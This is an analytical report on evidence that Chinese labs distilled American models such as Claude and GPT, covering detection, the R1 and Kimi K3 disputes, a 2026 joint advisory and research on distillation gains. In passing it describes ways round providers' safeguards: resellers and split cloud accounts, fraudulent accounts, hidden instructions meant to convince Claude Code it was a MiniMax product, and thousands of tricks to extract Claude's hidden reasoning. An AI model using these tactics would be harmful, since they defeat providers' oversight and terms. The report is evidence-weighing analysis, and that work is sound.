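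These documents show that many kinds of Chinese institution have distilled American models and that some saw no need to hide it. They don't show what share of Chinese labs or models depends on the practice, because the reviewers looked for cases of distillation instead of sampling papers at random. Measuring prevalence would require taking a random sample of, say, 1,000 Chinese papers on model training and counting those that used American outputs. The same count for American and European papers would show whether China is unusual.

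The documents also contain little information about volume. Even if each of the 300 described a dataset as large as the Shanghai team's 10,750 examples, the datasets would total about 3.2 million examples. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba had nearly that many exchanges with Claude on its peak day.

A paper that names GPT-4o also does not prove that its researchers evaded a ban. Some may have been allowed to use the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud, though training a competing model could still have broken OpenAI's terms.

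Cheung points out that publication takes one to two years, so the papers mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. He regards them as a lower bound on distillation, because Chinese organisations have good reasons to conceal it. That is plausible for the leading labs, but it is an argument about work nobody has seen. Cheung himself concludes that distillation plays an important role in Chinese AI but is "not decisive".

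### Exchanges that the counts miss or wrongly include

Anthropic can count only what it detects and can trace to a lab. It may see little of what happens on other companies' clouds. According to CNAS, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' questions and answers with the model's developer. A lab can also divide its requests between Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI so that each company sees only some of them, or use a routing service that presents its own credentials in place of the customer's. Anthropic's count also excludes second-hand logs and whatever labs obtained from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

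No source estimates how many exchanges Anthropic misses. The true number would be twice its count if it catches half of them, and ten times its count if it catches a tenth. Anthropic could measure its detection rate by running disguised campaigns against its own service and checking what share of the exchanges its detectors find. Neither its February nor its September account includes such a rate.

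Some of the exchanges Anthropic counts may never have become training data. Anthropic says Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to build software for training models and to help with research on model design, but it does not say whether the 151 million exchanges include that work. Anthropic's counts may also include ordinary programming by mistake, since Ant and ByteDance staff used Claude in their jobs, and many Alibaba staff apparently did too. CNAS concedes that when a reseller mixes a lab's requests with other customers' work, providers can't reliably distinguish the pattern of traffic from normal use.

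Failed and repeated requests inflate the numbers too. One lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning, and Claude rejected the vast majority. Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, but used most of them to clean up reasoning it had already collected. If cleaning one reasoning trace takes four exchanges, 3 million exchanges yield 750,000 cleaned traces. To compare its new model with Claude, a lab must also send Claude the test questions, and it might never train on the answers.

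These errors don't predictably cancel out. Anthropic's total probably understates how much US model output reached Chinese labs, because it covers one provider and leaves out purchased logs. But it could overstate how many Claude answers ended up in training data. The Alibaba count is less likely than most to overstate this, provided that most of the 151 million requests carried the fixed instruction.

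### Why the totals don't show whether a ban reduced the flow

Anthropic's ownership rule took effect in September 2025. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in its first disclosure after that and about 190 million in its most recent one. The count could have risen even if the ban was working, because Anthropic may have traced a larger share of the exchanges. For example, if labs made 400 million exchanges in the first period and Anthropic traced 4 per cent of them, it would report 16 million. If labs then made only 200 million and Anthropic traced 95 per cent, it would report 190 million, although the actual number had halved. Detection is unlikely to have improved that much, but a smaller improvement could still account for much of the increase.

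A falling count would be just as ambiguous. Anthropic reported the highest count for MiniMax in February but gave no count for it in September, when it described MiniMax's shell-company reseller instead. MiniMax may be collecting less than before, or it may be collecting the exchanges of a reseller's customers, which Anthropic would attribute to those customers.

The ban also changed what Anthropic was looking for, because a Chinese lab's Singapore subsidiary now had to hide its ownership to keep using Claude. Some of the fraudulent accounts in later counts may therefore belong to users who were ordinary customers before September 2025. Anthropic has published no count of distillation from before that date for comparison.

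Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by running its current detectors over stored traffic from before and after September 2025, if it still has the records, and publishing monthly totals. Demand for coding data was rising over the same months, so it would also help to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, which announced no ownership rule in that period. If Chinese labs' use of Claude grew more slowly than their use of GPT, that would be some evidence that Anthropic's rule had an effect, although the labs might only have switched from one American supplier to the other.

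## Testing whether a particular model was distilled

Even a complete record of exchanges would only show which answers a lab received. To show that the lab used them to train a particular model, an accuser has to connect them to training on the lab's own computers. Accusers have tried to do this with providers' logs, the model's behaviour, release dates and government intelligence, much of which is unpublished.

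### Logs, altered answers and watermarks

Logs are the best evidence of who asked a US model for what. In February 2026 Anthropic could match some requests to the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But a log ends once the answer is sent, so it can't show what the lab did with the answer.

A provider could narrow this uncertainty when the suspect model has open weights. Suppose Anthropic has stored 100,000 answers that Claude sent to accounts it attributes to Moonshot. It could have Claude generate another 100,000 answers to similar questions and keep them private. Using the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, Anthropic could then measure the probability that K3 assigns to each token in both sets. If the probabilities were clearly higher for the answers Anthropic had sent, K3 probably trained on them. Finding no difference would prove little, because later reinforcement learning can obscure the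 effect of that training. Outsiders can't run the test because they don't have the stored answers.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend another measure that could also serve as a test. They want US companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or a change of style, and the provider wouldn't tell the customer. If a provider added an odd habit only to its answers to suspect accounts, and the lab's next model showed the same habit, that would be good evidence of distillation. However, detectors could mistake an ordinary business for a distiller, and the business would then pay for worse answers without knowing why.

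Watermarks may eventually help too. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding words determine which one Claude writes. Anyone with the key can check a text for the resulting pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that training a model on watermarked text can leave a detectable trace of the watermark in the model.

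The watermark comes too late for K3, since Anthropic announced it on 14 August 2026, a month after K3's launch. It is also weakest in code, which seems to interest labs most, because code leaves few free choices of wording. The watermark doesn't identify the customer either, since a Claude answer copied from a public website would leave the same kind of trace as one bought from a transfer station.

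### When a model gives another model's name

Some Chinese models identify themselves as American ones. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* reports that Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi", and that DeepSeek V3's reasoning included "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly."

A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have been distilled from it, but it may also have picked up the name from the web. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, and any lab that trains on web pages will train on some of them. A model can learn from those pages that an AI assistant usually answers "who are you?" with "ChatGPT". *Some models don’t identify with their official name* notes that nearly all models gave that answer early on because they had no other evidence about what an AI assistant was. American models make the mistake too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered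 one question in Chinese by saying it was ChatGPT, but few people would take that as proof that Anthropic had distilled OpenAI's models.

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that separates the two explanations. The researchers trained one copy of a model on answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers written by people, then asked both copies what they were. The difference in how often the two copies identified as GPT measures the effect of training on GPT-4o's answers. For OLMo-3-32B, an open American model, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers identified as GPT 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for the copy trained on human answers.

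The 25-point difference shows that distillation can transfer an identity. But the 45.5 per cent rate matters more for judging an accusation, because that model was fine-tuned without any GPT-4o answers. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that a lab trained on GPT-4o's answers at 50 per cent, and the lab's model then identifies itself as GPT. At OLMo's rates, that reply multiplies the odds by 70.5/45.5, or 1.55, which raises the probability of distillation to only 61 per cent.

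The effect also depended on how recent the model's training data was. After training on GPT-4o's answers, every model family tested identified as GPT significantly more often except Pythia, an older family whose training text predates ChatGPT. Only models newer than OLMo identified as Claude more often. Plausibly, models learn the name from web text, and training on distilled answers makes them more likely to use it.

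A model that identifies itself as Claude is somewhat more suspicious than one that identifies itself as ChatGPT, because the background rate of claims to be Claude is lower. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3, with no instructions about its identity, gave its name as Kimi in six of ten runs and as Claude in the other four. With only ten runs, its true rate of claiming to be Claude could be between about 17 and 69 per cent. Zhipu's GLM gave its own name all ten times. The same post cites a study by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which Qwen and GPT models never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. K3's claims in that study came mostly from one phrasing of the question, so the rate depends heavily on how the tester asks.

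A lab can also easily remove this evidence by training the model to give the right name, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model was not distilled.

### When answers look alike

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), by Lee, Zhou and colleagues, combines an identity test with a similarity measure. In the identity test, software repeatedly rewrites prompts to get past a model's trained answer about who made it, and the researchers count the replies that contradict the model's real identity. For the similarity measure, a language model scores how closely the tested model's answers resemble GPT-4o's in style, logical structure and detail. Most of the well-known models they tested, both open and closed, showed signs of heavy distillation, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

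The scores can't show how the resemblance arose. Two labs that train on the same public pages, hire similar people to rate answers and reward the same tidy formatting will get similar models. The identity test can also give misleading results, because a prompt that pushes a model hard enough may just get it to role-play.

A comparison is more informative when it uses material that is scarce on the web. Testers quoted in thezvi's *On Kimi K3* noticed that K3's reasoning follows the same pattern as Claude's, for example by ending with decisions about formatting. Another tester found that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when the question mentions investing in Anthropic. Moonshot would have no obvious reason to train either habit. But collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning are available on Hugging Face, so these habits don't show that Moonshot obtained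 them through Claude's API.

Similarity tests are also likely to miss a lab that used Claude only to grade its own model's answers.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within ten days, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. That timing is consistent with distillation, since DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 was built on, that December. But neither company published the logs, and the Microsoft claim covers only what DeepSeek may have collected, not how it used the data.

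R1 was famous for its long reasoning, which was hard to copy from OpenAI because the obvious teacher, o1, hid its traces.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes another source for R1's reasoning. The lab first applied reinforcement learning to the V3 base model without giving it worked examples. Simple rules scored the model's attempts by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running the code. During this training the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on a demanding American mathematics competition.

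R1-Zero's output was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable reasoning examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and trained the base model again on the combined set.

Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. During peer review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Nature he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he said other labs' attempts to replicate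 DeepSeek's training method suggested it worked well enough without them.

The replications are the strongest evidence in the dispute because they don't depend on trusting DeepSeek or OpenAI. They make it likely that reinforcement learning produced most of R1's reasoning ability. But answers from OpenAI's models could still have been in other training data, such as the data that taught R1 to write letters or hold a conversation. Such data could explain why V3 has called itself ChatGPT, but so could the web pages DeepSeek described.

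### Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build K3. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, called the alleged distillation a heist.

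Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically, giving dates of 1 July for Fable 5 and 15 July for K3 and joking that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Other critics called the accusation political or raised the copyright question, which doesn't bear on what Moonshot did.

Xian's first date, 1 July, is wrong because that is when Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a shutdown. The model was first available from 9 to 12 June. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) puts K3's launch on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5's first release. Fable 5 was available on about 18 of those days. During the shutdown, Moonshot could still use anything it had collected in June.

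Xian is right that nobody trains a model of K3's size from scratch in 15 days, or in 37. According to thezvi, K3's training data ends in early 2026, so Fable 5 can't have contributed to pretraining. But the accusation doesn't require that, because a lab can train on a teacher model's answers in post-training.

The training would easily fit in the time available. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and thezvi estimates that K3 uses about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. Fine-tuning K3 on that many would take about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, which a thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed would finish in under six hours. Ten times as much text would take a little over two days.

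A lab could also have collected enough data in that time. At the average daily rate Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for that summer, across all Claude models, three days in June would yield about 750,000 exchanges, close to the roughly 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's last fine-tuning set for R1. A lab would still have to discard bad answers, train trial versions and check that the new data hadn't damaged other skills, so it would need this process ready before Fable 5 appeared. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours suggests that at least one Chinese lab had such a process.

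Using Fable 5 as a live grader would have been much harder. Lambert doubted that DeepSeek's scattered access would work for grading, and the same doubt applies to Moonshot. A job that relied on Fable 5's scores in June would also have lost them for nearly three weeks.

Some early testers found K3 strangely weak at cybersecurity for a model so good at code. One suggested that Fable 5's refusals might explain this, since a model distilled from Fable 5 can't learn from answers Fable 5 won't give. Anthropic's safeguards do block many cybersecurity requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a distiller would get that model's answers instead. But the same tester had seen the weakness in every open-weight model, and thought it more likely that these models reason less well.

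Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 data late in K3's training, but the timing doesn't show that it did. The evidence that K3 learned from some Claude model is considerably stronger. K3's reasoning habits and the name it sometimes gives itself both suggest this, and Moonshot had had access to older Claude models for much longer. Xian's reply doesn't address that broader charge, although Moonshot itself denied in late July that it had built K3 by distillation.

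### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory with allegations against six labs. The advisory is more specific than Kratsios's accusation because it names the American models each lab used and often the Chinese model that benefited.

| Lab | Period | US models | Chinese model and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Four Claude models, five GPT models, two Gemini 2.5 previews, Grok 4 | R1 and V3: legal work, agent tasks, question answering, writing |
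| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o for K2, Fable 5 for K3, and 16 others | K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 | Qwen: software engineering, customer service, character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus, three Gemini models | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models, five from the GPT-5 family | Step 4: coding, agent tasks |
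| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | No model named: reasoning |

The agencies say MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. StepFun spread its requests evenly over a pool of employees' accounts, according to SecureWorld. The agencies say Z.AI took billions of tokens, but they give no separate volume for the other five labs. They publish no logs, sample requests or training records for any of the six.

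Outsiders can at least check the dates in the agencies' allegations, and those in DeepSeek's entry are inconsistent. The agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out on 29 September 2025, eight months after R1 and after the alleged period had ended.

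DeepSeek kept updating both models, so "R1" and "V3" might refer to later versions. The table matches each American model with the first DeepSeek version released after it.

| US model | Available from | Next DeepSeek version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
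| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Counting later versions resolves part of the problem. If "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, every American model on the list could have contributed to at least one version. The Gemini entries also have some outside support. In mid-2025 Sam Paech, a developer who compares models' writing, found that R1-0528 favoured words and phrases similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

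But that reading doesn't fit the text well. The agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which means the original version, and no version of R1 came after GPT-5. A campaign that used Sonnet 4.5 also can't have ended in mid-2025. The most charitable explanation is that the agencies had a genuine list of the American models DeepSeek queried over a longer period, and linked it to the two DeepSeek models readers would recognise. In that case, the evidence of access may be sound while the claim about which model benefited is wrong.

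Other entries are similarly careless. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, which was released in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. They may have meant M2.1, an update released in December. They also list "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't OpenAI product names, though GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano are. The list for Moonshot includes one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have used without evading a ban.

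These errors show that nobody checked the list's dates before publication, so a claim that rests on the advisory alone, such as "significant" Fable 5 data in K3, deserves less confidence than the agencies' reputations would suggest. The errors don't show that the labs are innocent, and some of the entries agree with what Anthropic has reported from its own records, though that agreement is weaker evidence if the agencies got their information from Anthropic.

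### Is distillation the "core" of these labs' work?

The agencies' most sweeping claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the six labs' model development and not a supplement to it. They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. A large campaign shows that a lab wanted the data, but to call distillation the core, one would need to know how good the lab's model would have been without it.

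The published record fits the claim poorly for the labs that disclose most. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If it had also obtained 10 billion tokens from American models, that would have been less than 0.1 per cent as much. The comparison understates the value of those tokens, since a model learns more from a worked solution than from an average web page, but a lab still needs other text for the initial training. It also has to get its model's internal design elsewhere, because another model's answers don't reveal how that model is built. Moonshot says K3's new design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. K3 is also nearly three times as large.

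Gavin Leech, an AI researcher quoted by thezvi, guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15 per cent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains, with only 3 points from imitating Claude's text and 12 from using Claude to grade or select K3's own work. The guess isn't based on measurement, and it covers only the benchmark gains, not the whole model. Still, people with reason to take the agencies' side have reached a similar view. Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. thezvi, who favours restrictions on Chinese models in critical infrastructure, considers distillation clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

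DeepSeek's V3 report says that its famous training cost of $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments, which makes the figure misleading. The agencies instead call it misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At OpenAI's late-2024 list price for GPT-4o of $10 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens would have cost $100,000, adding less than 2 per cent to the total. If the agencies mean the billions that US labs spent building the teacher models, the omission is much larger, but no company counts its suppliers' research as its own training cost.

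It might be fairer to call distillation "core" to one stage of development at some labs. Alibaba sent millions of requests with a fixed instruction to write out Claude's reasoning, which suggests that distillation was a routine part of its post-training. The advisory doesn't make this narrower claim, and it gives too little evidence to judge whether the claim holds for StepFun and Z.AI.

### China's official replies

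According to Chen and Li, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless on 9 September, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had claimed that many US AI companies had themselves distilled Chinese models.

Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance and told Washington to stop its smears. In April, the Chinese embassy had called the White House's first accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

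Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry answered none of the allegations about particular companies, and that no company was known to have rebutted them either. DeepSeek could have embarrassed the agencies by pointing out that R1 was released before GPT-5. The ministries may not have known enough about the labs' training to dispute the details, or may have wanted to avoid questions about the allegations that were true.

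The Commerce Ministry's reply is also consistent with the labs having done much of what the agencies describe. The spokesperson defended distillation as something developers everywhere do, which would be an odd defence if the labs had never done it. The ministry rejects the description of the practice as an attack and the claim that it breaks the law, but it doesn't deny that Chinese labs trained on American models' answers.

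## Judging how much distillation adds to a model

Even with proof that a lab trained on an American model's answers, it would still be unclear how much the lab gained from them. If the gain is small, even a fully effective ban would barely slow the lab down. The gain depends largely on what the lab collects, because finished answers, reasoning traces, grades and practice problems each teach a model something different.

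### What each kind of output teaches

A lab that has only text from a stronger model (the teacher) trains its own model (the student) to predict that text by minimising the sum of −log p over the teacher's tokens, where p is the probability the student assigns to each token. A student trained on finished code for the largest-sum problem learns what a good solution looks like, but not how to arrive at one.

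Classical distillation draws more information from each token than training on the teacher's text does. At each position, it compares the student's probability p(v) with the teacher's probability q(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, and minimises Σ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)]. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "keep", 0.3 for "store" and 0.1 for "track", while the student gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Classical distillation raises the student's probability for "keep" and lowers the other two. But an API customer sees only the sampled word. If that was "store", training on the text raises "store" further and lowers "keep", although the teacher gave "keep" a higher probability. Over many samples from the same point, these updates would average out to the classical result. Text is therefore a noisier form of the same information, and a lab can partly compensate by training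 on more of it.

A student model may need little of the missing information. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained students on stored probabilities for just 15 candidate tokens at each step, 0.01 per cent of the vocabulary. A provider that returned even a short list of probabilities with each token could be revealing a good deal of useful information.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much reasoning traces add when student models learn to operate websites from a stronger model's records. Students trained on the full records completed 41.5 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a test of web agents, compared with 33.6 per cent for those trained on the same records without the reasoning. This difference of about 8 points, from the same set of actions, helps explain why Cheung calls frontier reasoning the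 main prize for Chinese researchers who distil American models.

A grade carries far less information. Suppose a student model writes four research summaries and Claude marks them 7, 5, 5 and 3 out of 10. The reinforcement learning method in DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) subtracts the average mark from each and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes summaries like the first more likely and ones like the last less likely. If all four score 5, the student learns nothing. Grades can therefore strengthen only skills that the student already shows sometimes. Lambert doubts that grading by the strongest American models helps Chinese labs much, because graders are messy to use in reinforcement learning and Fable 5 is too expensive to use as one.

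The last kind of output is practice material. Anthropic says some distillers want Claude to write tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. For example, Claude could write a new programming problem with 50 test cases, which a computer would use to score thousands of attempts by the student. The student receives none of Claude's solutions. But Lambert says finding good problems, especially ones with a carefully built environment to practise in, is often the hardest part. A lab can also get such help from its own models. DeepSeek had its V2.5 model write test cases for 7,655 programming contest problems, and checked the test cases against known correct solutions.

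### From copied style to copied reasoning

In the best-known early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70 per cent of them as equal or better. On tests of factual knowledge and coding, however, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT even when they were wrong. For example, when asked to compare two learning algorithms, the best of them produced a tidy, confident list with errors in every point.

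Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to trivia-style questions, the models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. Starting from a larger base model (one that has had only its initial training on a large body of text) also helped more than adding more conversations to the training data. Both findings have held up, but after 2023 base models got much stronger and teacher models began to write out long reasoning.

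*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how little text the newer kind of distillation can need. The team collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini for 59,029 questions, chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and clean, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. It reached 56.7 when the team made the model keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, while Gemini scored 60.0. The competition has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers, and the differences among the last three could easily be chance. The rise from 8 to 15 is better supported, because the model also improved from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent on a 500-problem test.

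Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer, according to the team's automatic grader, so the student was probably learning a way of working more than facts. Training on all 59,000 traces added little to the gain from the chosen 1,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which revisits the experiment, concludes that the reasoning ability was already latent in the Qwen model. If so, Gemini's traces mostly brought out a skill that the model had gained in Alibaba's pretraining.

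DeepSeek tried the opposite approach, with far more data. It trained six open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's training pipeline, using imitation alone. The best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8. The base model clearly matters a lot, since the smallest model scored only 28.9 per cent after training on the same data. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 70.0, below the Qwen model less than half its size.

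DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0 per cent, over 25 points below the distilled one. This is about the strongest published evidence that distillation is valuable, since training on another model's text produced gains that a long and expensive reinforcement learning run did not.

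Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found nearly the reverse. When both methods used the same practice questions, reinforcement learning beat distillation for almost every model they tried. The most likely reason is that their teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the 671-billion-parameter R1. A student gains most from imitation when the teacher is far ahead of it. Similarly, Ficek and colleagues found that the Nvidia model that started with the higher score gained much less. A leading Chinese lab in 2026 already has a strong model, so its gain from Claude's text should be smaller than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's gain from R1.

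In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, training a student model by imitation and then by reinforcement learning worked best, though they tested this combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Imitation made the student more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes reliable. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since it has nothing to reinforce if the student never succeeds.

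### Training agents on records of work

A model trained to act as an agent imitates records of whole tasks, including every command the teacher gave and every result. Most of the published work concerns software, and the usual test is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source programs.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 18,000 checked records and reached 52.6 per cent. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) trained another Qwen model of that size on 313,000 records and reached 62.2 per cent. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026), with over 200,000 records in nine programming languages, reported 61.7 per cent, and 36.8 per cent on a harder version of the test. The base models and teachers differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more data, but *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* used 17 times as many records as *SWE-Lego* and scored less than 10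 points higher.

Choosing records carefully can substitute for some of that volume. The ordinary method keeps any record in which the final fix works, even if the teacher took needless steps before finding it. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used only 1,800 records, curated for the quality of each step, and improved on the ordinary method by up to 10.8 points.

The two largest projects used Chinese models as teachers. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* used a large Qwen coding model, and *Open-SWE-Traces* used models from MiniMax and Alibaba. These models are open-weight, so an access ban cannot stop a lab from using them. If they were trained on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges of both companies, some of Claude's abilities and mistakes would pass indirectly to the new student model. *Open-SWE-Traces* warns that students probably inherit their teachers' errors.

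Researchers still use American models as teachers when training agents. *SWE-Next* (2026) trained its agents on 3,700 selected records of at most 40 steps each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A lab that copies Claude won't necessarily stay behind it. Several experiments in 2026 show that a student model can overtake its teacher, though mostly by a method that an API doesn't allow.

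Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, trained small agents to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. One small Gemma model started with a success rate of 16.5 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for its much larger teacher. During training, the student's success rate rose to 82.8 per cent, then fell to 73.7 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues explain this with a task that requires two correct decisions. A teacher that gets each one right 83 per cent of the time succeeds in 69 per cent of attempts (0.83 × 0.83). Suppose the student starts at 99 per cent on the first decision and 10 per cent on the second, so it succeeds about 10 per cent of the time. If training raises the second to 83 per cent before it harms the first, the student succeeds in 82 per cent of attempts. Further imitation then lowers its accuracy on the first decision to the teacher's 83 per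 cent. When they changed the training to preserve the student's successful choices where the teacher disagreed, the students finished up to 20 points ahead of their teachers.

In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a smaller Qwen student outperformed a larger teacher when training also took account of whether the student's own attempts succeeded. Plain imitation had left a substantial gap. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.11 per cent on six tests, compared with 73.82 for a teacher with 30 billion. The teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes the result less surprising.

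In all three experiments, the teacher model gave probabilities for each token in the student's own attempts, which Claude's API does not do. A lab that has only Claude's text could still surpass Claude by first training its model to imitate that text and then using reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can score, because those scores don't depend on Claude's ability. Whether a lab succeeds depends on its own reinforcement learning.

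The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, either. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a student with 0.6 billion parameters got a more useful training signal from correct solutions in its own style than from larger models. A student nearly three times its size could sometimes make better use of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled greatly to update their training recipes to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better. If that holds for Chinese labs, losing access to the newest Claude would set them back less than its lead in tests suggests.

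### Are 150,000 exchanges a lot?

It is hard to tell from a number of exchanges how much they affected a model. Anthropic's first count for DeepSeek, disclosed in February 2026, was 150,000 exchanges. The R1 paper describes a fine-tuning set of 804,745 examples, so the exchanges would amount to less than a fifth of that set even if every one became a training example. At R1's average length of 5,355 tokens, they would contain about 0.8 billion tokens, against 4.3 billion in the full set. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 billion tokens for the full set, which is more than the paper's own figures imply. The comparison is only about size, because DeepSeek made the R1 examples mainly with its own models, a year or more before Anthropic's disclosure.

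The number looks even smaller next to other training sets. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 514,000 examples for software engineering alone, and Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts.

The R1 paper also contains a good reason for caution. After DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's base model on a few thousand reasoning examples, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0, so most of the gain on that test came from the few thousand examples.

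What 150,000 exchanges are worth also depends on their purpose. The table supposes that DeepSeek used all of them for one thing.

| If every exchange were | 150,000 would supply | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A finished reasoning example | 150,000 examples | 804,745 in R1's fine-tuning set; 1,000 in *s1* |
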